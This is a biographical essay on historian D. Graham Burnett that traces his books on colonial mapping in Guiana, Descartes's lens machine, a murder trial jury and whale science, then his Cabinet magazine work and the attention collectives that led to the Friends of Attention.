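# D. Graham Burnett: historian of science and writer on attention and AI

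## Education, academic career and the first books

D. Graham Burnett is the Henry Charles Lea Professor of History at Princeton University. As a historian of science, he studies how people in the past came to know nature, and the institutions, tools and beliefs involved. He has written about maps, lenses and whales, and has more recently become a public critic of the business of capturing attention.

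Burnett discovered the history of science in his first term as a Princeton undergraduate, in the autumn of 1989. Three weeks into Michael Mahoney's survey course on the Scientific Revolution, he went to Mahoney's office and asked how one became a historian of science. *Exploring history and the history of exploring* (Marcus, 2001) quotes him as wanting to know how a "mish-mash of mathematics, epistemological musings, and parlor tricks" had displaced a worldview centred on theology. Mahoney told him to try one of the parlor tricks by building a model of a lens-grinding machine from René Descartes's description and seeing what he learned. The model was still in Mahoney's office twelve years later.

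It also gave Burnett a senior thesis, on mechanical lens making in the seventeenth century. He took his A.B. in history in 1993 as salutatorian, which meant he had the second-highest grades in the class and gave the Latin address at commencement. He also won the Pyne Prize, Princeton's highest undergraduate award. A Marshall Scholarship, which pays for American graduates to study in Britain, took him to Trinity College, Cambridge, where James Secord directed his doctorate in the history and philosophy of science. There he turned from lenses to exploration. Burnett told Marcus that the places where European explorers met other peoples looked like good places to study how science could change a worldview. In 1995 he went to Guyana as a lecturer accompanying an expedition.

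According to Burnett's *Curriculum Vitae*, he met the requirements for the doctorate in 1997 and Cambridge awarded the degree in 2001. By then he had been a visiting fellow and lecturer at Yale (1995–97), a member of Columbia's Society of Fellows in the Humanities (1997–99), and a fellow of the New York Public Library's new Center for Scholars and Writers (1999–2000). He joined the Princeton faculty as an assistant professor in autumn 2001.

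In 1999, the year before his book on maps came out, Burnett won the Newberry Library's Nebenzahl Prize in Chicago for scholarship in the history of cartography. He later held Princeton's Christian Gauss preceptorship, which supports research by promising junior faculty. His curriculum vitae dates it 2004 to 2007, and is a better guide than the biography on his website, *D. Graham Burnett*, which gives only 2006. From 2009 to 2011 he held a Mellon New Directions Fellowship, which pays established humanities scholars to train in a field outside their own, in his case the visual arts. SOF/Heyman's *D. Graham Burnett*, a Columbia biography, describes him as working on connections between the visual arts and the sciences. In 2013–14 he held a Guggenheim Fellowship, which supports scholars and artists with a strong record of work, at the Bard Graduate Center in New York.

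### Masters of All They Surveyed

Burnett turned the Cambridge thesis into his first book, *Masters of All They Surveyed* (2000), which is set in British Guiana, now Guyana, Britain's only colony on the South American mainland. In the 1830s the settlers lived along the coast, and British maps left most of the interior blank. By the end of the century the interior had borders that governments were prepared to fight over. Burnett wanted to know how this changed, and much of his answer concerns one traveller, Robert Schomburgk.

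Schomburgk was a Prussian who had failed in business. He lost his possessions in two fires, one in Virginia and one on the Caribbean island of St Thomas, according to the Royal Geographical Society of South Australia's *Schomburgks Twelve Views of Guiana 1841*. He then surveyed Anegada, in the British Virgin Islands, on his own initiative, and his map so impressed the Royal Geographical Society in London that it sent him to Guiana. From 1835 to 1839 he travelled up the colony's rivers for the society. It told him to fix the position of their sources, connect his maps with Alexander von Humboldt's from further west, and report on the country's rocks, plants, inhabitants, soil, climate and "future capabilities".

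He worked by traverse survey, in which the surveyor records the direction and distance of each leg of a route, draws the legs end to end, and usually corrects the line with fixes from the stars. For example, a 10-mile leg on a bearing 30 degrees east of north runs 10 × cos 30°, or about 8.7 miles, north and 10 × sin 30°, or 5 miles, east. The surveyor marks the next camp at that position on the sheet and starts the following leg from there.

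Any error in the marked position carries over to the next leg. If the bearing is 5 degrees out, the camp is plotted almost 0.9 miles from its true place. Ten such legs in the same direction, with the same compass error, put the end of the line nearly 9 miles out. A star fix does not depend on the earlier legs, so the surveyor can use it to correct the line if the sky is clear and the rapids have not damaged the sextant.

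In his thesis, *Traverse surveys and the geographical construction of British Guiana, 1803-1844*, Burnett (1997) calls this kind of survey a "problematic source of geographical knowledge", only partly because of the arithmetic. In a triangulated survey, teams sight each point from several others and can check one another's work. A traverse depends on one man's route through difficult country, what he noticed, and how ill he was at the time. Britain still used this knowledge to draw its borders.

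Schomburgk used landmarks to turn his journey into a border. A line of compass legs means little to anyone who was not there, so a surveyor needs places that other people can recognise, and Schomburgk recorded them in pictures as well as in figures. His *Twelve Views in the Interior of Guiana* (1841) showed the colony's striking sites to readers at home, and Burnett uses the plates to trace how myth and local history helped to make each site a landmark. Schomburgk even treated a flower as a landmark. He sent home the giant water lily then called *Victoria regia*, which drew crowds at Kew, and his map includes the words "Victoria regia discovered" almost as if they marked a hill.

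In 1840 Schomburgk drew up boundaries for the colony on the principle that they should follow permanent, recognisable natural features. *The Boundary Dispute*, an appendix on the episode, records that the Foreign Secretary, Viscount Palmerston, had the claim sent to Brazil, Venezuela and Surinam with an invitation to object, and at the same time ordered a survey of the line and permanent markers along it. Britain therefore announced the border before surveying it. Schomburgk did the survey under a Crown commission, making three more journeys between 1841 and 1843. According to Cambridge University Press, the resulting "Schomburgk Line" became the basis for fixing the borders with Brazil and Venezuela at the end of the century.

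The legend of El Dorado gave this exploration a history and a way to promote it. Sir Walter Ralegh had made two disastrous expeditions to Guiana in search of the golden city, and Burnett treats them as the reference point for later explorers. Schomburgk used the legend with some care. When he was still asking the Royal Geographical Society for money, he did not promise gold, but pointed out that Guiana's mountains resembled Brazil's and would "stand alone" among such ranges in South America if they held no valuable minerals. He later claimed to be the first to reach the site of Ralegh's El Dorado, a claim that appears in the publisher's description at Powell's. In a way, mapping the site finished Ralegh's journey for Britain. But William Hilhouse, a planter who explored the same rivers a little earlier, played down El Dorado and looked for better cotton.

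In *It Is Impossible to Make a Step without the Indians*, an article published soon after the book, Burnett (2002) gives Hilhouse a larger role. He argues that scientific exploration cannot be separated from colonial reconnaissance and administration in the writings of Hilhouse and Schomburgk. Before the abolition of slavery, about 80,000 enslaved Africans and 4,000 European settlers lived on the Guiana coast, and the planters relied on Amerindian allies from the interior to hunt runaways. Hilhouse's expeditions maintained those alliances and helped to earn him the title of "quartermaster general of the Indians". Schomburgk was an abolitionist who had watched shackled captives drown when a Spanish slave ship ran aground off Anegada. He arrived a year after abolition and faced a different colonial problem, the collapse of the plantations' labour supply.

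Neither man could travel without Amerindian crews. Schomburgk's first expense account includes a sextant and a plant press, but also fishhooks, ten pounds of glass beads and fifty-three gallons of rum, because expeditions traded their way from settlement to settlement. This complicates the thesis's picture of a "solitary" explorer, since Schomburgk had two dozen people with him on the river, although only his name appeared on the title page. Burnett tries to find traces of these people by looking for omissions in the published accounts and passages cut from the manuscripts.

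Burnett opens the article with a case that explains what he thinks his discipline is for. On the Rupununi River, Schomburgk took a hammer to a rock formation that his twenty-four Amerindian companions called Karinampo. They had pushed the expedition all the way upriver but refused to help him chip the stone. Schomburgk later recorded a Carib and Akawaio story in which the good spirit Makunaima shut demons up in rocks so they could not harm people. The case raises the question of whether he was collecting a geological specimen or disturbing something dangerous. Burnett says that he cannot write the history in which Makunaima acts, because his readers would not believe it. But he can ask how gneiss came to count as real when the demons did not, and how some people came to be believed when they spoke for nature.

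The map collector Susan Gole reviewed the book in *Myths not maps make a nation's borders* (Times Higher Education, 2002). She admired the research and found the story absorbing, but she thought that Burnett, who set out to explain the place of maps and explorers in the history of imperialism, had given only an account of Britain's claims to one colony. She also complained that a main theme, the uselessness of surveying such terrain at all, becomes clear only in the conclusion. She added that many other countries could have illustrated the same lesson, that no number of surveys can create a boundary that does not exist on the ground. If she is right about that, Burnett's argument applies beyond Guiana, though he demonstrates it only there. But "useless" is too strong a word for lines that, by Gole's own account, almost brought Britain and the United States to war.

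Jordana Dym, a historian of Latin America, reviewed *Masters of All They Surveyed* for the journal *The Americas* in 2004. She later co-edited *Mapping Latin America* (2011), to which Burnett contributed two pieces.

### Descartes and the Hyperbolic Quest

The undergraduate project took the longest to reach print. The American Philosophical Society published *Descartes and the Hyperbolic Quest*, a monograph of about 150 pages, in 2005, sixteen years after Mahoney's suggestion.

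Artisans had been making spectacle lenses since the thirteenth century, but after Galileo turned a telescope on the sky in 1609, they lacked the skill to make enough good lenses to meet demand. For example, *The Craft of the Lens* reports that by 1617 a friend of Galileo's was disappointed to learn that his correspondents in India, to whom he had sent a telescope, already had plenty.

Descartes thought the problem was the lens's shape. Grinders made spherical surfaces because two pieces of glass rubbed together at random wear towards a sphere. But parallel rays that pass near the edge of a spherical lens cross the axis closer to the glass than those that pass near the middle, so the image blurs. A hyperbolic surface corrects this. If light enters through a flat face and leaves through a hyperbolic one whose eccentricity (a measure of how open the curve is) equals the refractive index of the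 glass, about 1.5, all rays parallel to the axis meet at a single focus.

Hyperbolic lenses were hard to make because no simple rubbing motion produces a hyperbola. In 1629 Descartes invited a young instrument maker into a secret project to build a machine that would cut the curve by itself. The publisher's summary of *Descartes and the Hyperbolic Quest*, reproduced by MNG Bookshop, stresses that no human hand was to touch the lens. The machine would cut a shape specified by reason, without the craftsman's judgement. The project collapsed, but better-equipped people, among them Huygens, Hooke and Newton, pursued the same goal for decades. Christopher Wren designed his own engine in 1669, and the drawing in The Royal Society's *Engine for grinding hyperbolic glasses* is little more than a shaded geometrical diagram. The whole quest was in roughly that state, with sound geometry that nobody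 could reproduce in glass.

### A Trial by Jury

In 1999, Burnett was correcting the proofs of *Masters of All They Surveyed* when he received a jury summons. The summons led to *A Trial by Jury* (2001), a memoir and his first book for general readers.

The defendant, Monte Milcray, admitted stabbing Randolph Cuffee to death in Cuffee's Manhattan apartment on the night of August 1, 1998. He said he had mistaken Cuffee for a woman and had then fought off a rape. The prosecution said the two had already been lovers, and pointed to more than twenty stab wounds, many in the back. Milcray had changed his story several times, but the state offered no convincing motive. Burnett became foreman only because the original foreman disappeared during the trial.

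Burnett reveals the acquittal in the book's opening, *How It Ended*. The twelve jurors deliberated for twenty-three hours in a small, bare room over four days, during which armed guards accompanied them everywhere, even to the lavatory. One juror went to hospital and another tried to escape. One of Burnett's fellow jurors, whom he calls Adelle Benneth, was also a historian of science, and she led the side that wanted a conviction.

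The jurors first quarrelled over procedure. Burnett proposed that they consider self-defence first, because the state had to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt, and if it had failed, no charge could stand. Others wanted to start with whether Milcray was guilty of murder or manslaughter. Burnett suspected Benneth of acting strategically, since a long discussion of the wounds would favour conviction. The judge told them to take the charges in order, but in the end they voted on self-defence anyway.

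An argument about the limits of law swayed the doubters. Benneth asked why anyone should obey a law that produced an unjust result. Dean Kossler, a vacuum-cleaner repairman whom Burnett had at first dismissed as a stereotype, replied that justice belonged to God and that the jurors had only the law to apply. Burnett then pointed out that for days the state had decided where they slept and whom they could telephone, and argued that a heavy burden of proof exists to protect citizens from that power. All twelve wrote "not guilty". They also sent the court a statement that the verdict was right in law but not, in the end, really just.

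Burnett's deeper trouble was with reaching a verdict at all. In a passage quoted in *The Attentionauts* (Blackman, 2026), he contrasts scientists and mathematicians, who may actually solve problems, with himself as a custodian of "unanswerable questions", such as how people should live. He insists that these questions "are not stupid". In his view, the purpose of thinking and talking for a humanist is largely more thinking and talking, but a jury has to stop. At first he quietly hoped for a hung jury, which would have left the case open to interpretation, "like art", but he later decided to try for unanimity. Writing the book then let him turn the trial back into a text with open questions, which he could not do in the jury room.

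In *A Rare Account of a Jury's Inner Workings*, Aronson (2001), a prosecutor, criticized the hung-jury idea. Aronson credited Burnett with admitting his discomfort but thought he should have been more ashamed of it, because a mistrial would have passed the ordeal to twelve other people and put the victim's family and the defendant through a second trial. This objection is hard to answer, since a mistrial does far more harm than a seminar that ends without a conclusion.

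Other reviewers worried about how Burnett saw his fellow jurors, some of whom he called "idiots" in his notebook. The Nation's *A Verdict on the System* suggests that the jurors may have revolted against his agenda because they thought he was rushing them, a simpler explanation that he seems never to have considered. James Traub, in The New York Review of Books, suspected that Burnett overvalued intelligence, and that something in the process had lifted the jurors above their individual limits. Burnett's own account supports Traub. Kossler's speech did at least as much as the foreman's, and jurors Burnett had rolled his eyes at spotted details in the crime-scene photographs that the police and the defence had missed.

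Burnett's account of the law also drew an objection. He told the jury that the rule of law must never bend, because a law that could bend could also be used to reach a particular person. In *A Room With a View*, The New Republic's reviewer countered by citing John Wigmore, the American authority on evidence, who held in 1929 that juries exist partly to fit general rules to particular cases. The reviewer also found Burnett's eloquence in the jury room almost too good to be true. Readers cannot check it, because Burnett worked from his own notes, interviewed none of the other jurors and did not go back to the trial record. He says each of the others would contest his version.

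Simon Stow, a political theorist then at Berkeley, was the most sympathetic reviewer on what the book meant for academics. His review, *A Trial By Jury*, treats the book as proof that a scholar can be useful in public without giving up rigour, so long as he makes some concessions to practicality. Burnett told Marcus, in *Whales on trial*, that jury service had made him think about "the role of courts in the production of knowledge". In the next trial he wrote about, a New York jury had to decide whether a whale was a fish.

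## Two books on how people came to know whales

Burnett spent about ten years on the history of whale science and wrote two books from it. His curriculum vitae shows that he lectured on the dolphin researcher John C. Lilly in 2002 and on the New York whale trial in 2004. The first book, *Trying Leviathan* (2007), is about the trial. Its title puns on both words. "Trying" also means boiling the oil out of a whale, as the anthropologist E. N. Anderson noted in *Ethnobiology Letters*, and Burnett hoped that "Leviathan" might trick a few admirers of the political philosopher Thomas Hobbes into buying a book about whales.

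### Trying Leviathan

A New York State law against contaminated oil required inspectors to gauge, inspect and brand all fish oil sold in the state. Anyone who evaded them owed $25 a barrel. Leather tanners, who used whale oil, wanted the inspections, according to Marcus. Samuel Judd, an oil dealer, bought three uninspected barrels of sperm whale oil, and James Maurice, the inspector, sued him for the $75 penalty. Judd replied that his oil was not fish oil because a whale was not a fish.

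The Mayor's Court heard the case on 30 and 31 December 1818. Maurice's lawyers appealed to common usage rather than dispute anatomy with the naturalists. One of them, a Mr Anthon, told the jury in his opening to read the statute by "common and popular usage" and to ignore learned opinion, as quoted in Lateral's *when whales were fish*. The lawyers brought evidence that New Yorkers included whale oil when they talked about fish oil. They also cited scripture, and in Genesis God makes whales with the other sea creatures, a day before the land animals.

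Judd's main witness was Samuel Latham Mitchill, a former United States senator and the country's best-known naturalist. Carl Linnaeus, the Swedish founder of modern classification, had reclassified whales as mammals in 1758, citing their lungs and warm blood among other things. Mitchill testified that "a whale is no more a fish than a man", and that only politicians and lawyers still pretended otherwise. William Sampson, an exiled Irish lawyer, cross-examined him. Marcus reports that, in Burnett's view, Mitchill entered the courtroom as one of New York's leading intellectuals and left it "a laughingstock".

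The court also heard from people who knew whales through their work. Preserved Fish, a veteran whaling captain, agreed with Mitchill that whales were not fish, basing his testimony on what he had seen of the animals. Several merchants explained how the trade made, used and classified its oils.

The jury took fifteen minutes to find for Maurice. Judd asked for a new trial, but the presiding judge, Richard Riker, waited because the legislature was considering a new oil bill. Whale-oil merchants, having lost in court, lobbied for the change. The new act limited inspection to fish liver oil, which exempted whale oil whether or not whales were fish. Riker took this to imply that the old law had covered whale oil, so he refused the retrial. *Maurice v. Judd, 1818*, published by the Historical Society of the New York Courts, records that Maurice then resigned because his post was worth too little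 under the new law.

In a summary of the book, Burnett (2009) explains that he replaced the question "What is the nature of a whale?" with "Who knows the nature of the whale?" The lawyers had done the same, because a trial soon turns into a contest over witnesses. He gives one chapter each to ordinary New Yorkers, naturalists, whalemen and traders, and argues that each group had a plausible account of the whale that suited its occupation. A whaleman could read a whale's skin in a way no professor could, while a trader sorted animals by what the factory could do with them. Burnett also found that taxonomy, the science of classifying living things, was still "very much up for grabs" between Linnaeus and Darwin, a period historians had usually treated as its golden age.

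His larger subject is the place of scientific experts in a democracy. In 2008 he had a class of Princeton freshmen argue Judd's appeal before three graduate students in black robes, using only what people knew in 1819. The team for Judd argued that a country that let juries override learning would later lose wealth and power. The team for Maurice asked why citizens should be governed by forms of knowledge they could not understand. Burnett thought both teams had identified the real issue. He traces the problem back to the seventeenth-century quarrel between Hobbes, who feared that a club of experimenters would rival the sovereign's authority, and the chemist Robert Boyle, who thought the experimenters could be trusted to supply facts.

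The verdict alone is weak evidence for this argument. A juror could accept all of Mitchill's anatomy and still find for Maurice, since the legislators who wrote "fish oil" may well have meant to include whale oil. Burnett has better evidence in the public response, which shows that people at the time clearly thought the case was about more than a statute. Newspapers from Maine to Arkansas covered it, and satirists attacked Mitchill's claim to speak for nature at all.

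In January 2009 the journal *Historically Speaking* published a forum on the book, with four scholars and a reply from Burnett. Benjamin Cohen, a historian of soil science, made the most direct criticism, that Burnett had kept too close to Manhattan. Most of the country was farmland, Cohen argued, and people there trusted a neighbour whose work they could see over a distant expert. Burnett took the point "squarely on the chin". Cohen also doubted Burnett's suggestion that Mitchill was a relic of an earlier age. He thought Mitchill might have been speaking for a future age, when scientists would draw their authority from things hidden inside whales and soils. Burnett found the idea attractive but warned that positivism, the nineteenth-century philosophy that confined knowledge to observable facts, does not allow for a hidden inside.

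Thomas Bender, a historian of New York's intellectual life, extended the argument more than he disputed it. He pointed out that the city's young naturalists wanted to be free of wealthy patrons as well as the crowd. Not long after the trial they expelled DeWitt Clinton, their grandest patron, from their society, and in 1826 the painter Samuel Morse founded an academy that artists would run themselves. Burnett agreed, and added that William Whewell coined the word "scientist" in the 1830s by analogy with "artist", just as the two groups were growing more separate.

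Joyce Chaplin, a historian of early America, noted that in 1768 Benjamin Franklin and his cousin Timothy Folger, a Nantucket whaling captain, charted the Gulf Stream together. By 1818 a whaleman and a man of science were on opposite sides of a courtroom argument, and Chaplin linked the change to independence, which had cut Americans off from British learned societies. She wondered whether great powers are good at declaring universal truths and small ones at disputing them. Burnett called the question exciting and "far beyond my remit", and said that historians still understood little about how science and democracy were connected in the nineteenth century.

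The sharpest disagreement was about *Moby-Dick*. Herman Melville's narrator, Ishmael, sides with the whalemen and defines a whale as "a spouting fish with a horizontal tail". Cyrus Patell, a literary scholar, read this as the attitude of a cosmopolitan New Yorker, who starts from what creatures share and then enjoys their differences. Burnett disagreed because Ishmael goes to sea when he can hardly stop himself from knocking people's hats off in the street, and calls the voyage his substitute for suicide. Burnett's reading of the novel is more convincing, but he passes over Patell's more relevant point, that Ishmael's joke classification keeps open an argument that naturalists wanted to close.

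The book won the Hermalyn Prize in Urban History from the Bronx Historical Society and the New York City Book Award from the New York Society Library. Burnett's curriculum vitae dates both awards to 2008, but his website dates the Hermalyn to 2007. Anderson, who had written one of the few books on how ordinary people classify fish, called the book "witty, well-written, concise, and delightful".

### The Sounding of the Whale

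In *The Sounding of the Whale*, a book of about 800 pages, Burnett (2012) follows cetology, the scientific study of whales, dolphins and porpoises, through the twentieth century. He shows how little people knew about whales at the start of the century. In December 1911 the journal *Nature* printed a photograph of a rorqual, a whale with a pleated throat, labelled it a right whale, and never corrected the mistake. A few months later, at a lecture on whaling in London, the chairman asked the speaker whether a whale was really a fish.

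Burnett warns his readers that there are no whales in the book, "only words about whales". He asks how experts came to know about these animals and what effects that knowledge had. He had asked the same questions, on a much smaller scale, about Schomburgk's maps in *Masters of All They Surveyed*.

Early in the century, biologists mostly studied whales at whaling stations, because research at sea was expensive and difficult and the stations had plenty of bodies. They stood on greasy platforms with a knife and a notebook while workers cut up the carcasses. Wright (2016), in *D Graham Burnett, The Sounding of the Whale*, highlights the British zoologist Sidney Harmer, who tried to use the little data available to restrain the growing industry. Britain then paid for the Discovery Investigations, a multi-ship programme that studied the life histories and migrations of the large southern whales.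 It was meant to provide a basis for "rational regulation" of whaling, and it also served British designs on Antarctic islands and waters.

Burnett argues that working conditions shaped whale science. Biologists at whaling stations had to get used to killing, grinding and cooking on an industrial scale, and they depended on the whalers for every specimen. A 2012 post titled "The Sounding of the Whale" on the economics blog Marginal Revolution quotes his harshest conclusion, that a science founded to protect whales became "nothing less than an obstacle to many conservation policies". He thinks the science was reasonably complete by then but could not do what its founders had wanted.

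After the Second World War, governments set up the International Whaling Commission, which Burnett describes as the first formal international body for managing a biological resource. It was supposed to turn scientific findings into worldwide rules. In a 1952 speech that reflected the commission's early optimism, Birger Bergersen, a leading member of its scientific committee, called the floating factory ship "a scientific institute of the first rank". He later toned this down to say that the ship could serve as a scientific laboratory.

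The commission faced what economists call a commons problem. Whales lived in the open ocean and belonged to nobody, so each fleet kept the whole profit from a whale it killed, while all the fleets shared the loss of that whale's future calves. A fleet that held back mostly left more whales for its rivals. Scientific advice could help only if the members agreed to act on it.

The advisers knew this, and Burnett treats them as shrewd political actors. They put much of their effort into what sociologists call boundary work, deciding which questions counted as scientific and which as political. For example, how many whales a stock can spare looks like a scientific question, and how fast a country should shrink its fleet looks like a political one. Scientists who strayed into politics risked their standing as neutral experts. But if they stayed out, the commission could accept their findings and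 still put off the cuts.

Mathematical models of whale populations changed the argument over whether whales were "still plentiful", because people who disagreed now had to say which number they rejected. In an imaginary stock of 10,000 whales that grows by 5 per cent a year, whalers can kill 500 a year indefinitely. If they kill 1,000, the stock falls to 9,500, the next year's growth is only 475, and the same catch does more damage. Burnett argues that models became powerful tools for forcing agreement on hostile parties. He insists that nobody can understand how this happened without working through the mathematics, the people and the order of events, and he refuses to reduce the episode to a lesson for a think tank.

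How much the scientists' closeness to the industry mattered is still open to question. According to the University of Chicago Press's summary of *The Sounding of the Whale*, whaling nations quashed or widely flouted well-meant regulations. If that was the main problem, more independent biologists might have written better reports without changing what governments did. Burnett's explanation works best for the years when members could use gaps in the evidence as an excuse, because scientists who relied on the whalers were badly placed to fill those gaps quickly. The two explanations are compatible, but they suggest different remedies.

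#### John C. Lilly and the dolphins

In the long sixth chapter, Burnett tries to explain why so many people in Europe and North America came to love whales in the 1960s and 1970s. Much of his answer starts with John C. Lilly, a physician who had worked on breathing equipment for wartime airmen and then put electrodes into the brains of conscious monkeys at the National Institute of Mental Health.

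In 1949 Lilly drove to Maine with two friends to collect the brain of a stranded pilot whale, but it had already decomposed. In 1955 he joined seven other researchers at Marine Studios, a Florida ocean park, to map the brains of anaesthetised dolphins. The anaesthetics and Lilly's respirator failed, and the team put down five animals. He went back in 1957 and 1958 with electrodes he could drive into the brain of a conscious dolphin, and three more animals died.

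These visits convinced Lilly that dolphins learned much faster than monkeys to press a switch that stimulated a pleasurable part of the brain. An injured dolphin, back in the tank, also seemed to him to call to others, who came to help. When he played back his tapes, he became convinced that the animals were copying human speech. In a 1962 lecture he described a feeling of "weirdness", as if he had come to the edge of a vast unknown region.

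Burnett is sceptical about the evidence. He asks whether a dolphin could have pressed the switch while convulsing or trying to escape the restraints, a possibility he had never seen anyone raise. Trainers already knew that dolphins look after one another. Forrest Wood of Marine Studios had compared their whistles to a dog's barking, which is language only in a loose sense. Lawrence Kruger, who had been on the 1955 trip, studied the brains collected on it and found little to support Lilly's grander claims.

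But Lilly had a public following. The anthropologist Loren Eiseley called the import of the discoveries "tremendous", and Lilly ranked them with the blows to human self-importance that Freud had listed. During the 1960s he ran a laboratory on St Thomas, in the Virgin Islands, where his team tried to talk with dolphins. According to BlueSci (2014), he hoped that teaching them English would help people to communicate with extraterrestrial life. The work ended amid rumours of animal abuse and drug use. His ideas had lost their scientific standing, but the environmental movement took them up. By 1974 the passage about "weirdness" had appeared in *Mind in the Waters*, an anthology from the Sierra Club, a leading American conservation group, celebrating the consciousness of whales and dolphins.

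Burnett does not say whether Lilly was right about dolphin minds, so his book does not tell readers how clever dolphins are. Asked what the whales were saying, he answers, "I have no idea." He withholds judgment as a matter of method, which he admits puts him at odds with environmental historians. They might use a scientific estimate of whale numbers to explain what happened to an ocean, while a historian of science wants to explain how people came to believe the estimate. Burnett considers the difference "basically insurmountable".

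#### Reception

Greenberg (2012) opens his New York Times review, *How Scientists Came to Love the Whale*, with whale carpaccio on a menu in Norway and a memory from 1970s television that came to him before he could order it. In a passage that the University of Chicago Press reprints, he calls Burnett "gifted and often very funny" and values the book most for explaining why politics still obstructs environmental policy. The Guardian's reviewer, whose review is reproduced in Marinet's *The Sounding of the Whale*, admired "an astounding piece of research" but found the prose "sometimes mannered". That is fair, and Burnett himself concedes that archival histories of this kind are often not very pleasant to read and expects some political scientists to find his detail tedious.

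Burnett's chapter on population models shows mathematics achieving what years of committee diplomacy had not, so the Times Literary Supplement went too far in reading the book as "a stinging criticism of science and its methods". The British Society for the History of Science shortlisted the book for its Dingle Prize, and it received an honorable mention in the American publishers' PROSE awards.

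The sixth chapter reached its largest audience through television. BBC Four showed Christopher Riley's documentary *The Girl Who Talked to Dolphins* in June 2014, and Burnett's curriculum vitae describes it as based on that chapter. According to Wellcome Collection's *The girl who talked to dolphins* (2014), Riley interviewed participants in the St Thomas experiments, while Burnett explained the scientific world Lilly came from. In his Spectator review, *The girl who had sex with dolphins*, Walton (2014) accepted the film's claim to cover an extraordinary moment in animal science, though he thought "bonkers" a better word than "remarkable".

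In both books Burnett asks how experts gain or lose the public's trust, and in both, being right has little to do with it. Mitchill was right about whales but was ridiculed. The whaling commission's scientists had an official role in setting the rules, but their science depended on the industry they were supposed to restrain. Many of Lilly's colleagues did not believe his claims, but those claims won over a public that wanted to save whales.

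## From Cabinet magazine to a movement about attention

While writing the whale books, Burnett also edited Cabinet, a small New York magazine of art and culture. He became an editor in 2007 according to his curriculum vitae, or 2008 according to his website, and Cabinet still lists him as one. The magazine started in 2000 and went fully online in 2026. Cabinet says it aims to combine the popular appeal of an arts periodical with the depth of a scholarly journal, in language that non-specialists can follow. Each of its sixty-eight print issues had a theme, such as "Hair" or "Bubbles", and some regular columns, including one in which three writers had to explain an object that the editors could not identify.

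At Cabinet, Burnett could trace a small subject across fields that an academic journal would keep separate. He wrote about crosshairs, skywriting and spinning hubcaps. "Black Glass" (2012–13) paired the iPhone with the Claude glass, a dark mirror that eighteenth-century tourists used to view landscapes.

He also published under invented names. As "Yara Flores" he wrote *Spirit Duplication*, about the ditto machine, a copier that schools once used to print purple worksheets. The essay opens by claiming that every technology is a metaphor, and asks whether that is its first or second purpose. People may have made swords to kill their neighbours and later used them to express violence, or the expressive purpose may have come first. A historian writing for a journal would need evidence to choose, but Flores could leave the question open. Cabinet's *Yara Flores*, a list of the pseudonym's contributions,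 dates the essay to autumn 2010, a year later than Burnett's curriculum vitae does.

### The seminars with Jeff Dolven

Jeff Dolven, a professor of English at Princeton, joined Cabinet soon after Burnett. The two ran evenings at the magazine's Brooklyn space where people read the poet James Merrill with a Ouija board, or smashed clay tablets inscribed with Sappho's verses and made new poems from the pieces.

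In 2008 they began teaching a graduate seminar, "Critique and Its Discontents", that mixed reading with physical exercises. Burnett described one of these in a 2025 interview. For the week on observation and description, he and Dolven spent an hour in the woods before class and caught about two dozen insects and spiders in small vials. They handed these out with instructions for prolonged looking and exercises in description. After half an hour they collected the vials, gave everyone a poem by Emily Dickinson, and had the class follow the same instructions with the poem.

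Suppose students are told to spend five minutes writing down only what is there. A student looking at a beetle would note that its left feeler has stopped moving, but not that it seems frightened. A student reading Dickinson's "A Bird, came down the Walk" would note that the first line ends in a dash and that a comma comes before "raw", the word describing the worm the bird has eaten. Literature students tend to go straight to what the bird stands for, and this exercise would make them wait. Burnett concedes that it might sound stupid but calls it "revelatory". This is a teacher's memory of his own class, so it is weak evidence that the method works, but it shows what he means by a protocol, a set of instructions that directs a group's attention without specifying what they will find.

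In "Experience", a 2015 seminar, each student chose a poem, picture, piece of music or ordinary object, and every week wrote instructions for experiencing it in a particular way. The students then swapped instructions and carried them out. One student told another to sleep on a grave with a Chopin nocturne playing on headphones.

All this came from Burnett's view that over the past seventy-five years the humanities have copied the sciences, adding to knowledge in small peer-reviewed steps, and that the results are often dull and have little to do with how to live. He had already put the question of how to live at the centre of his work in *A Trial by Jury*. He wanted the humanities to learn from the arts rather than the sciences. In another seminar, "The Art of Deception", participants wrote false scholarship in their own fields and presented it at a mini-conference that followed all the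 academic conventions. Burnett says it left him with a "queasy hangover", but he did the same thing on a much larger scale outside the classroom.

### From the Third Bird to the Strother School

In 2004 Burnett joined the Order of the Third Bird, a loose artists' group that meets to give sustained collective attention to works of art. The name comes from a story about the Greek painter Zeuxis, who painted a boy carrying grapes. One bird was frightened by the boy, another pecked at the grapes, and the third stood still and looked at the painting.

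Heller's New Yorker article *The Battle for Attention* (2024) describes the Birds' standard procedure, which lasts twenty-eight minutes, with a bell every seven. In the first phase, Encounter, members wander until they find the work, usually one that everybody else ignores, such as the painting next to the bathroom. In Attending, they line up in front of it and look in silence, trying not to analyse, interpret or judge. During Negation, they try to clear the work from their minds, and some lie down. In Realizing, they line up again and ask what the work needs, which might be a different wall or children climbing on it. Afterwards they write down what happened and compare notes, usually in a café.

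Heller took part on condition that he did not describe the experience in print, so readers have to rely on what members say it does for them. He does give a funny account of how it looks from outside. In 2014 a group of Birds tried to attend to a mural in the lobby of Goldman Sachs, the investment bank, and continued from the pavement after security sent them away. When the police arrived, Len Nalencz, the English professor who had called the action, explained that they were just looking at the art. The group had by then reached Negation, so a guard correctly objected that nobody was looking.

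The Birds split over publicity in 2011, when the Warhol Foundation invited them to an event in Philadelphia. According to Blackman, some members wanted to stay hidden, while Burnett and Dolven were among those who welcomed the invitation. They formed ESTAR(SER), a public collective that presents itself as researching the Order. The name plays on the two Spanish verbs for "to be". ESTAR is short for the Esthetical Society for Transcendental and Applied Realization, and SER for the Society of Esthetic Realizers, which the first society has supposedly absorbed.

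Its members wrote for an imaginary peer-reviewed journal about the Birds, and in 2021 Burnett and two co-editors published a selection of more than 750 pages, *In Search of the Third Bird*. The book is scholarly metafiction, meaning invented history with the footnotes and conventions of real scholarship. Its narrators are hapless researchers who never quite catch up with the Order, and it mixes genuine scholarship on attention with made-up events and authors. One of these authors, "Molly Gottstauk", had already written for Cabinet. Co-editor Catherine Hansen told Heller that the book makes fun of the pressure on the humanities to treat works of imagination with scientific rigour. Some Birds find the project precious. Adam Jasper, an architectural historian and a Bird, called the effort "huge" and the effect "marginal".

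The group turned to politics in November 2018, when Burnett helped organise a five-day symposium on practices of attention at the São Paulo art biennial. Jair Bolsonaro had just won Brazil's presidential election. Burnett recalls participants saying that the aesthetics of attention was fine, but there was now an "urgent political catastrophe", and some of the Birds decided they had to change course. In 2019 several of them, now calling themselves the Friends of Attention, met at an artists' residency in Narrowsburg, New York, and began drafting *Twelve Theses on Attention* (2022).

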